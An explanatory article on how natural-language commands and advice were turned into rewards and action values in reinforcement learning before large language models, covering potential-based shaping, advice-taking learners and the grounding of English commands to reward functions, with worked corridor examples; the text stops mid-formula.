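# Turning Language into Reward in Reinforcement Learning Before Large Language Models

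## What does it mean to turn language into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in most applications a programmer writes the rule that produces it, called the reward function. Turning language into a reward means replacing some or all of that rule with a procedure that starts from words, whether a command ("go to the green room"), a piece of advice ("keep away from the stairs") or a description of the surroundings. This is useful because most people can say what they want a robot to do, but few can write a reward function for it.

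The idea of teaching a machine by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace it to John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it. Reinforcement learners that took advice appeared in the 1990s. Until about 2021, researchers had no large language model (a network trained on vast amounts of text, like those behind today's chatbots) to translate words into reward, so they wrote the translation by hand or trained a small model on a limited set of sentences paired with examples.

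### A robot in a corridor

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

For example, a robot stands in cell 1 of a corridor of four cells. Cell 4 is a green room, and someone tells the robot, "Go to the green room." The states are the four cells, and the actions are one step left and one step right (a step left from cell 1 leaves the robot where it is). The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the green room, which ends the attempt, or episode, and 0 for any other step.

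A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one collects, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps after the first step by γᵏ, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the green room earns 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A robot that steps back once on the way needs five steps and earns 0.656.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward after taking it. If the robot acts as well as possible from then on, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 1 and stepping right from cell 2 is worth 0.9. Stepping left from cell 2 is worth 0.729, because the robot then has to come back. Once the robot has these values, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest value in each state.

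The difficulty lies in learning them. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

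### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

If the table starts at zero, every correction is also zero until the robot first reaches the green room by chance. Only the value of stepping right from cell 3 changes then. The value of stepping right from cell 2 can change only on a later visit, and the value for cell 1 later still. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes the same pattern in most games. Only the final position carries a reward, and the learner has to pass its value back to earlier positions, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

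A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and positive only on success. In four cells it does little harm, since random steps soon reach the end, but it does far more when success takes a long and specific series of actions. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates this with a toy task in which the agent flips one bit at a time in a string of n bits and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a random target. Beyond 40 bits, which allow more than a trillion strings, standard algorithms fail because they never receive any reward except −1. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), the ordinary learners mastered 8 bits but did no better than chance at 16.

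Commands in words tend to produce sparse rewards. A robot told to go to the green room either gets there or doesn't, and a faithful translation of the command gives no credit for getting halfway. Occasional random actions don't help much with such rewards. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they are unlikely to trace out a long path by luck, and that the agent can get stuck in familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

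### Potential-based shaping

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the task's own reward. Careless shaping changes the task. Suppose the programmer gives the robot a reward of 0.5 for each step towards the green room and no penalty for a step back. After discounting, walking straight in now earns about 2.17, while pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever earns about 2.63, because every second step is rewarded. A robot that learns to maximise its reward will therefore never reach the green room. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the best-known real case, a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm built in 1998. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly.

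Ng, Harada and Russell found a way round this in 1999. Their method gives every state a number, its potential Φ, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. The agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F does not change the set of best policies, whatever the potentials are. They also proved that, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward, no other bonus on transitions preserves the best policies in every environment.

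The corridor shows why it works. Give cells 1, 2 and 3 the potentials 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and give the green room 0.

| Move | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | F | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.160 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| 3 to green room | 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.81 | −0.486 |
| Total | | | | −0.200 |

The total is minus the potential of cell 1. Suppose the robot instead goes from cell 1 to 2, back to 1, and then on to the green room. It loses 0.22 on the step back, and the five discounted contributions again add up to −0.2, so pacing back and forth no longer earns extra reward.

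Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for any episode that runs from a first state s₀ to a last state s_N. If U is the discounted total without shaping and U_Φ the total with it, then

U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel and the sum is called telescoping. Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so it can't favour one policy over another. The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s). In cell 2, the values 0.9 (right) and 0.729 (left) become 0.5 and 0.329, and right stays ahead by the same margin.

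That leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends. If the process never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks it to nothing. In a task with episodes it can do real damage. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One pays a reward of 0 and has potential 1000; the other pays 100 and has potential 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping the first pays 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the wrong one. The cure is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in, including one that a time limit cuts short. (The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that merely pass through it.)

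*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes a drawback of requiring zero potential at the end: in tasks with a single rewarding goal, all episodes that miss the goal get the same total. A robot that runs out of time in cell 3 collects −0.2, just like one that never left cell 1. The paper's method deliberately drops the condition, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

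### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it, and it holds for bad potentials as well as good ones. If the potentials in the corridor rose towards the wrong end, the best policy would still lead to the green room, but the early bonuses would push the robot away from that room.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives none but whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in every state. Given the same experiences, the two always make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the values in a state, as it does in most common methods. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values. If that guess is too low, a learner may need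 time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once.

Even an ideal potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a Q-learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. Every correct move then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every wrong move earns less. The agent learned fast when its Q-values started at 0, but had still not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. When the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. A mediocre action can look better than the untried ones when the values start at −1, and the agent keeps repeating it.

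In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) proved that certain kinds of shaping reduce the experience a learner needs, though they noted that little formal work exists on the question. Researchers still use the 1999 construction. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, the potential comes from a model trained on images and text.

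### Grounding, and rewards inferred from behaviour

Potentials and reward functions take states as input, but a command is a string of words, so a system has to ground the command by linking its words to the objects, states or actions they refer to in an environment. For "go to the green room", it has to connect "room" with certain cells, "green" with a reading from a colour sensor, and "go to" with the event of entering. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) list some reasons this is hard: people leave out steps (the robot may have to open a door first), use different words for the same thing, and give instructions at different levels of detail.

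When nobody has written a reward function but somebody can demonstrate the task, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour. The answer is never unique. A person who walks from cell 1 to cell 4 may be heading for the green room, the end of the corridor, or a window. The shaping theorem adds infinitely many more candidates, since R and R + F have the same best policies for every potential, so even perfect behaviour can't be used to distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) systematically works out which changes to a reward function can't be detected from a given kind of data. Words can remove some of the ambiguity. If the demonstrator also says "go to the green room", the window becomes a much less likely explanation.

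### Where language can enter the learner

A system that has grounded the instruction "go to the green room" still has to use the result somewhere in the learning process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tasks that are defined by language from tasks that the agent could learn without it, where language only helps. The four places described below include both kinds of task.

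A program can use the command to adjust the robot's table of action values. It turns the command into a rule, such as "if the green room lies to the right, raise the value of stepping right", and adds 0.3 to the matching entries. The environment still gives a reward of 1 on arrival. The robot initially favors stepping right, but if the advice was wrong, experience gradually corrects the values, because Q-learning converges from any starting values if the robot explores enough and the learning rate falls suitably.

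**An added shaping reward.** A separate module compares the robot's behaviour with the command as it acts and adds a small bonus when the two match. Goyal and colleagues used written instructions this way in an Atari game. The environment's reward still defines success. If the bonus is potential-based, misreading the command slows learning but does not change the best policy. Any other form of bonus may change what the robot ends up doing. Wiewiora showed that a potential on states is equivalent to a change in the starting action values. That result does not cover the rule about stepping right, because the rule favours one action over another in the same state.

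Language can also specify **the goal itself**. Both of those methods assume an environment that already rewards the right thing, but a robot in somebody's house gets no such reward. The command "Go to the green room" then has to become the reward function, which returns 1 if the new state is inside a green room and 0 otherwise. "Go to the blue room" yields a different function, but the learning algorithm stays the same. This is turning language into a reward in the fullest sense, and it is also where mistakes do the most harm. If the system has linked "green" to the room with the potted plant, the robot will learn to go to that room, and no other reward exists to correct it.

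Language can describe states. Each cell might carry a caption, such as "bare corridor", "corridor beside a green door" or "green room", and the policy takes the caption and the command together as input. The reward function doesn't change, but the captions can help the robot reuse what it learned about green doors in a building with another layout. Luketina and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Narasimhan and others in which notes such as "randomly moving enemy" described the figures in a game. The agent learned to predict from these notes how a figure would move, and that knowledge carried over to new games.

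Najar and Chetouani also list two other points where advice can enter, the policy and the individual decision. A teacher who overrides the robot's next step is intervening in an individual decision. Such advice can work well, but it bypasses rewards and values.

### The language tools of the period

The systems that read these sentences were modest. Many relied on a hand-written grammar and a parser that converted a sentence into a formal expression. An expert programmer had to write the grammar, and users were limited to the phrasings that the programmer had foreseen. Word vectors, common from about 2013, represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in large bodies of text, so "scorpion" and "spider" have similar vectors. A recurrent encoder reads these vectors one at a time and combines them into a single vector for the sentence. Researchers often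 trained the encoder from scratch on the few thousand sentences they had collected. To get enough data, most groups used template language, which consists of sentences that a program generates from a small fixed grammar. Luketina and colleagues note that without knowledge from a wider body of text, a system that had learned "fetch a stick" could not be expected to cope with "return with a stick".

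## How did early learning agents take advice stated in words?

In the first advice-taking learners, advice changed the agent's action values, which are its estimates of how good each action is, rather than its reward. A person watched the agent play, noticed a mistake and wrote a rule, and a program built the rule into the part of the agent that makes these estimates. People wrote most advice in small formal languages because programs in the 1990s could not reliably parse English.

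### Rules as parts of a neural network

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, used a Q-learner that computed action values with a neural network instead of a table. The network's inputs described the current situation, and each output was the value of one action. Hidden units between them combined inputs and passed the result on. An observer could stop training at any point and type instructions in a simple programming language.

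*Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, Nandivada's (2000) lecture slides on the paper, reproduces two instructions. The first tells the agent to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The second applies when the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near, and there is room to push east. It tells the agent to repeat a loop of pushing east and moving east until it is no longer surrounded or can no longer push.

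A compiler turned each instruction into new hidden units, using a technique for building networks out of logical rules. Eliassi-Rad (2001), in *Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract Information*, gives sample weights for a rule with two conditions. Each condition counts 5 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the unit subtracts 6 from the total. The unit then applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose its link to the output for "move east" has a weight of 0.5. The first instruction then works like this:

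| Enemy near, west | Obstacle near, north | Sum | Unit's output | Added to the value of moving east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Yes | No | −1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| No | No | −6 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The second half of the instruction, "then north", requires memory, so the network also receives its last action and a record of which rule units were active one step earlier. A second hidden unit switches on if the rule applied on the previous step and the agent has just moved east, and it raises the value of moving north. In the loop, two such units alternate until the exit condition is met.

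From then on, Q-learning adjusts the new units' weights along with all the others in the network. If moving east in this situation is worth 0.5 less than the network predicted, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the link's weight from 0.5 to about 0.45. The weight hardly changes when the rule doesn't apply, because the unit's output is then close to zero. Weak links to the other inputs let training add a condition that the observer forgot. Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik (2002), in *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract*, explain that the group chose the word "advice" because the agent refines what it is told instead of blindly obeying.

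The test was a small video game. Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of the 1994 paper, describes a 7-by-7 grid on which the agent flees enemies, avoids obstacles and collects rewards until an enemy catches it or 500 steps have passed. Agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set of advice and trained for 2,000 more. The baseline agents trained for all 3,000 without advice. Nandivada's slides give these averages:

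| Advice | Total reward | Enemies eliminated | Survival time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
| Escaping when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised the total reward, by 30% to 52%. The advice about enemies also produced the most eliminations, and the advice about being surrounded produced the longest survival, so the agents were evidently using the content of the rules. The agents ended up with about the same reward whether they received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes.

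Gustafson objected that extra units give the network more to learn and might increase the training it needs. The comparison in the table doesn't settle this, because it shows a higher reward after equal training, not whether the same reward was reached sooner. In a longer paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik reported that a second round of advice brought further gains, and that their method was more powerful than a naive use of the same advice.

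Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik later applied the idea to an assistant that searched the web for pages such as somebody's home page. A user could tell it to strongly favour a page whose title contained "Joe" followed by "Smith's home page", or to avoid pages that never mentioned "Smith", which the compiler turned into negative weights. The network had one input for every word in every position that mattered, about a million in all, which was far too many to learn from rated pages alone. The advice made the problem manageable by giving large weights to the few words the user had named and leaving the rest near zero.

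### From English to a soccer rule

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to write their advice in plain English. They worked with keepaway, a part of simulated soccer in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a 20-metre square. The keepers earn a constant reward for every time step they keep the ball. The keeper with the ball uses 13 distances and angles to decide whether to hold it or pass to one of two teammates.

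A separate advice unit stores the rules. At each decision, it checks which rules apply, then adds a fixed 2.0 to the value of any action they recommend and subtracts 2.0 from any they warn against. The keeper chooses an action by the sum of this advice and its own learned estimate, so it can learn to cancel a bad recommendation by lowering its estimate for that action by 2.0.

The researchers wrote four rules after watching the players, and ran five trials with each rule and five without advice. Keepers did consistently better when told to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. Telling them to pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field, if no opponent was there, also helped. Telling them to pass along an open lane helped less, and warning them against passes along the edge of the field seemed to help in only one trial. To the researchers' surprise, the hold rule raised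 the keepers' level of play without making them learn faster.

Keepers with several rules usually beat keepers with none, but did worse than keepers with a single rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspected that conflicting rules cancelled each other out. If one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, the keeper's preference between the two doesn't change.

The group had only partly built the system for translating English into these rules. Its output was CLANG, a formal language that coaches use to instruct teams in the RoboCup simulator. For training data, the group took 500 CLANG statements from a 2003 competition and wrote an English version of each. A program then learned rewriting rules from the pairs. For the sentence "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10," one rewriting rule replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition, and another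 replaces "pass to player 10" with a formal action. A third joins the action to the player who should perform it, and a fourth joins the condition and instruction into a complete CLANG rule.

The learned parser translated about a third of the sentences outside its training data completely correctly, and most of the others mostly correctly. But a translation that loses only the word "don't" turns a warning into a recommendation. The playing experiments avoided translation errors by using rules already written in CLANG. They also gave the players all-round vision, so that the advice unit could always tell correctly whether a rule applied. The paper showed that formal advice could help a learner and that a program could translate some English advice, but it tested the two separately.

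### Advice that the data can outvote

The Wisconsin group next looked for a more systematic way to weigh advice against experience. An earlier version of their method accepted rules such as "if the goal is at most 15 metres away and the angle past the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees, the value of shooting is at least 1". Few people know what an action value of 1 means. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, let the adviser write "prefer shooting to passing" instead. Formally, in every state x that meets the rule's conditions,

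Q_shoot(x) − Q_pass(x) ≥ β

where β is the margin by which shooting should win. The requirement is a soft constraint, which means that the learner may violate it at a price. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, write the quantity that the learner minimises as

model size + C × misfit to the data + μ × misfit to the advice

The model is a weighted sum of features for each action, and its size is the sum of the weights' absolute values. C and μ set the penalties for disagreeing with the data and with the advice, respectively.

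A simplified case shows how the learner weighs advice against data. Let D be the value of shooting minus the value of passing in one situation, and ignore model size. The games played so far suggest that D is −0.5, while the advice requires it to be at least 0. Raising D from −0.5 towards 0 increases the penalty for misfit to the data by C per unit and reduces the penalty for misfit to the advice by μ per unit. The total penalty is therefore lowest at 0 if μ is larger than C, and at −0.5 if C is larger. In the full system, many situations share the same feature weights, so the result can lie in between.

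Maclin and colleagues also reduced the penalty for ignoring advice as the agent gained experience, multiplying it by e^(−games/2500). The penalty falls to 37% of its starting value after 2,500 games and to about 2% after 10,000. They tested the method in BreakAway, in which two attackers try to score against a goalkeeper. Over ten runs, agents with preference advice earned significantly more reward after 25,000 games than agents with advice about values, or with none. By then the advice had almost no direct weight. Its benefit presumably lasted because agents that shoot at sensible moments early on collect better examples to learn from.

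In a harder version, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, Torrey and colleagues gave a single rule about when to shoot. Advised agents scored more often than unadvised ones until about 1,750 games, after which both groups levelled off at roughly one goal every two games. The keepaway rules, by contrast, had improved the level of play but not the speed of learning. Good advice helped in both games, but its form alone doesn't predict whether agents will learn faster or end up playing better.

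An agent in this scheme can follow advice, follow it approximately or ignore it, as *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2009) explains. The paper applies the same method to rules that a program had extracted from an agent's experience in another soccer task. A person still had to state which players and objects in the two tasks corresponded, and could add advice about the differences between the tasks, such as to shoot when close to the goal. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) handles mistakes differently, by letting a person overwrite old advice with new advice that contradicts it.

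### Learning what the words mean by playing

All these systems needed someone to write rules or pair sentences with rules. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay avoided both in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2011), more than a decade before agents built on large language models began to read game manuals. They gave their agent the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II, which was written for human players.

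Before each move, the agent simulates many continuations of the game and uses their final scores to train a neural network that estimates action values. Given a state and a possible action, the network selects the sentence of the manual that seems most relevant and labels each word as describing an action, a state or neither. It then uses matches between those words and the situation in the game as additional features for estimating the action's value. The game score trains the choice of sentence along with the rest of the network, without any labels for which sentences are relevant, so a sentence that leads to poor estimates gradually becomes less likely to be selected.

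The agent beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 moves in about 54% of games, compared with 17% for a simpler agent that had no text. A network with a similar hidden layer but no manual won 26%, so some of the gain came from a more flexible model. The agent won about 40% when the manual's words were shuffled into random order, so keeping the sentences intact added about 13 percentage points. The shuffled manual still contained useful vocabulary, and matching single words to objects on the map may explain part of its advantage over no text.

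In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl instead collected descriptions of play in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They trained an encoder-decoder network, then common in machine translation, on descriptions of behaviour paired with the states and actions they described. On a new map, the network estimates how well each possible action fits that kind of description. The agent combines this estimate with its own preferences when it chooses what to try, a method known as policy shaping. It learned better than both a plain Q-learner and a standard version of policy shaping. The network can advise the agent in situations that nobody has commented on, but the advice is only as good as the network's prediction of what a person would say there.

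### What bad advice costs

Advice in the action values can act just like a shaping reward, as Wiewiora showed, and a little algebra explains why. Let Q(s, a) be the estimates of the learner that receives the shaping reward, so that the learner without it has Q(s, a) + Φ(s). After the same step, the error of the learner without shaping is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum. The error becomes

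[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is exactly the error of the learner with shaping. Both therefore make the same correction, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) forever.

The bonus from advice such as "step right" depends on the action, so it can't be moved outside the maximum over actions. In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well, so the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The values the agent learns are then too low by Φ(s, a), and it has to add that amount back when it chooses an action. Without this correction, good advice can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In cell 2 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. A potential of 0.3 for stepping right lowers its learned value to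 0.6, so a robot that compares the learned values directly will go left.

The soccer keepers fit this pattern. Write f for a keeper's own estimate and A for the fixed advice of ±2.0. Kuhlmann and colleagues used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that looks at the next action actually taken. In its one-step form, the error is

r + γ[f(s′, a′) + A(s′, a′)] − [f(s, a) + A(s, a)]

This is the error of a learner that trains f alone with the shaping reward γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a) and adds A back when it chooses an action. The advice unit in effect supplied shaping rewards, although it did not change the reward function.

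A learner with a table of values eventually recovers from bad advice of this kind, but the recovery can be slow. Suppose the robot in cell 2 already has the correct values in its table, always takes the action with the highest value, and learns at a rate of 0.1. Somebody then wrongly advises it to step left. If the advice adds 0.3 to the value of stepping left, the robot steps left six times before right looks better again. If it adds 2, the robot steps left 62 times. The larger error lasts disproportionately long because it spreads. Each time the robot returns from cell 1, the inflated value of cell 2 raises the value of cell 1, which makes stepping left look better than it is.

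A learner that estimates values from features may not be able to correct bad advice completely. Kuhlmann and colleagues saw an advantage in letting the advice unit and the learner use different features. But if a bad rule applies to only some of the states that have the same features for the learner, the learner can't cancel the rule in those states without distorting its values for the others.

Advice may slow learning even when it can't affect the final policy. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues used advice only to decide which unknown parts of a grid world an agent should explore first. They wrote it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually get the key, and then go to the door". The agent eventually explores everything it can reach, so in deterministic worlds it converges to an optimal policy however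 bad the advice is. Yet in a room full of nails, agents told to get the key and go to the door quickly found a decent route, then took longer than agents without advice to find the best one. On larger random maps with deadly holes, agents without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch keys and open doors wasn't enough, because the agents kept falling into holes. Agents did best when they were also advised to avoid holes and nails.

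## How can an English command become a reward function for a robot?

A household robot has no game score to learn from, so when its owner says "push the star to the green room", a program has to infer a reward function from the command.

Many command-following robots used no reward, and their programs translated the command directly into a sequence of actions. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) objected that such a sequence often suits only one situation. For the robot in cell 1 of the corridor, "go to the green room" could become "right, right, right". If the green room is on the left in the next building, those steps lead away from it. A robot that moves by turning and rolling forward doesn't even have an action called "right". A reward of 1 for being in a green room stays correct in both cases, because it describes a result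 and leaves the actions open.

The robot still has to choose its actions, so it uses a planner, a program that computes a policy from a reward function and a model of what each action does. Any planner works, as Karamcheti (2018) explains in *Grounding Natural Language to Goals for Abstraction, Generalization, and Interpretability*, and the learned link between words and rewards can transfer to a robot with different actions if both robots represent tasks in the same way. The second robot must, for instance, also be able to tell whether it is in a green room. Commands such as "Take three steps forward" fit this approach badly because they describe the actions themselves, and Karamcheti notes that it sometimes matters exactly how a robot does a task.

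### Describing the world as objects

*Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) uses a grid called Cleanup World, where an agent can push toys between coloured rooms through open doorways. According to Vroman's *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), the pushing follows the rules of the puzzle game Sokoban, so a toy doesn't move if a wall or another toy is behind it.

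The group represented this grid as an object-oriented MDP, a format that Diuk, Cohen and Littman introduced in 2008. An ordinary MDP could number the grid's states, but the reward for "push the star to the green room" would then be a long list of state numbers, and a new layout would need a new list. In an object-oriented MDP, the designer defines classes of objects (agent, room, doorway and toy in Cleanup World) and gives each class attributes, such as position or colour. A state is a set of objects with particular values for those attributes. The designer also writes propositional functions, which are tests that return true or false for given objects. For example, isStar(toy) tests a toy's shape, isGreen(room) tests a room's colour, and toyIn(toy, room) tests whether the toy is in the room.

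With these tests, a programmer could reward the agent whenever toyIn(t₁, r₁) is true, where t₁ is one specific toy and r₁ one specific room. That reward is useless in a house with other toys and rooms. A lifted reward function refers to objects by description:

R(s, s′) = 1 if s′ contains a toy t and a room r for which isStar(t), isGreen(r) and toyIn(t, r) are all true, and −1 otherwise

This works in any layout that has a star and a green room. The tests isStar and isGreen can also be replaced with tests for another shape and colour, so the same pattern covers "push the circle to the red room". The remaining step is to translate the English sentence into the right pattern and tests.

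### From demonstrations to words

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues trained their program on commands, each paired with a demonstration of somebody carrying it out. The examples did not specify which reward each command meant.

The demonstration gives the first clue. If a candidate reward is the right one, the demonstrator's steps should look sensible in its light. The program computes the action values Q for the candidate and assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

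Pr(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum is over all available actions. Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose that cell 1 of the corridor is a blue room, and that a person starts in cell 2 and walks right into the green room. With β = 10 and γ = 0.9, the two possible goals compare as follows:

| Step | Probability if the goal is the green room | Probability if the goal is the blue room |
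|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Both steps | 0.74 | 0.02 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the green room now has a probability of about 97%. When nobody has listed candidate rewards, the group's IRL method searches for the propositional function weights that make the demonstration most probable. In the paper's illustration for "push the star into the green room", the weights are 1.91 for the toy being in the green room, 1.12 for the agent touching the toy, and 0.80 for the agent being in the green room.

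The next job is to pass this evidence on to the words. Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, and here the hidden part is the reward behind each command. It alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely it is that reward Rⱼ lies behind command Sᵢ and its demonstration Tᵢ:

zⱼᵢ ∝ Pr(Rⱼ) × Pr(Tᵢ | Rⱼ) × the product of Pr(w | Rⱼ) over the words w in Sᵢ

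The second step re-estimates the word probabilities by counting how often each word occurs with each reward. A command that belongs to Rⱼ with probability 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a command. (A small constant keeps unseen words from getting a probability of zero.)

A made-up case with two commands, "go to green room" and "push star to green room", shows the effect. Let all words start out equally likely, and let each demonstration favour the correct reward by nine to one. After one round of counting, the word probabilities are:

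| Word | If the task is taking the star | If the task is going to the room |
|---|---|---|
| go | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| star | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| green | 0.20 | 0.24 |

"Green" occurs in both commands, so it does little to identify the task, but "go" is now strong evidence for going. In the next round, the words of "go to green room" favour going by about 18 to 1. Together with the demonstration, they raise the probability of the reward for going from 90% to over 99%.

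### Where counting words fails

For their own test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used six sentences, three for taking the star to the green room and three for going there. They first obtained the two rewards by IRL, then trained the word probabilities and gave the agent two new commands in the same grid. The agent chose the reward under which the words were more probable:

| Command | Taking the star | Going to the room | Choice |
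|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to green room" | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Going (right) |
| "Go with the star to green" | 8.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.10 × 10⁻⁵ | Going (wrong) |

For the first command, the odds favour going by about 480 to 1. For the second, they still favour it by about 25 to 1, so the agent walks to the green room and leaves the star behind. The researchers attributed this error to the weight the model gives frequent words, in this case "go". Because the model only multiplies word probabilities, it would return the same odds if the second command were scrambled into "green to star the with go".

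The experiment used six training sentences, so it could show only that the mechanism works. The sentences were also unusually clean. Vroman explains that the group had shown animations of the agent to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to write matching instructions. About a third of the instructions were badly malformed or inappropriate. For the experiment, the researchers picked sentences by hand, kept only the last verb in each and cut whatever seemed irrelevant.

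The 2012 paper also described a more ambitious system, which the group had only partly built. A semantic parser would turn each sentence into a logical form, and another component would construct new lifted rewards by matching these forms with the features that IRL had found important. At the start, the parser would have "green" listed as an adjective and "room" as a noun, but neither word would be linked to anything in the grid.

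### Commands as a foreign language

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014), in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, separated the description of tasks from the model that handles the words, so that they could try different word models with the same tasks. One model that the group adopted was IBM Model 2, which researchers at IBM had developed around 1990 for translating between French and English. In place of French, the group used a machine language for rewards. (Papers of the period call this component a "language model", but it is a translation model.)

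MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues describe the procedure in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, using a simulated home with three rooms (red, green and blue) and two chairs (yellow and blue). The designer provides two lifted tasks, going to a room and taking an object to a room. For "take the yellow chair to the red room", the right description is the second task plus the constraints that the object is yellow and the room is red. The program writes this description as the token string "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", where "block" is the class of all movable objects.

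IBM Model 2 then estimates how probable the English command e is as a translation of the machine string m:

Pr(e | m) = the product, over the words eᵢ, of Σⱼ a(j | i) × t(eᵢ | mⱼ)

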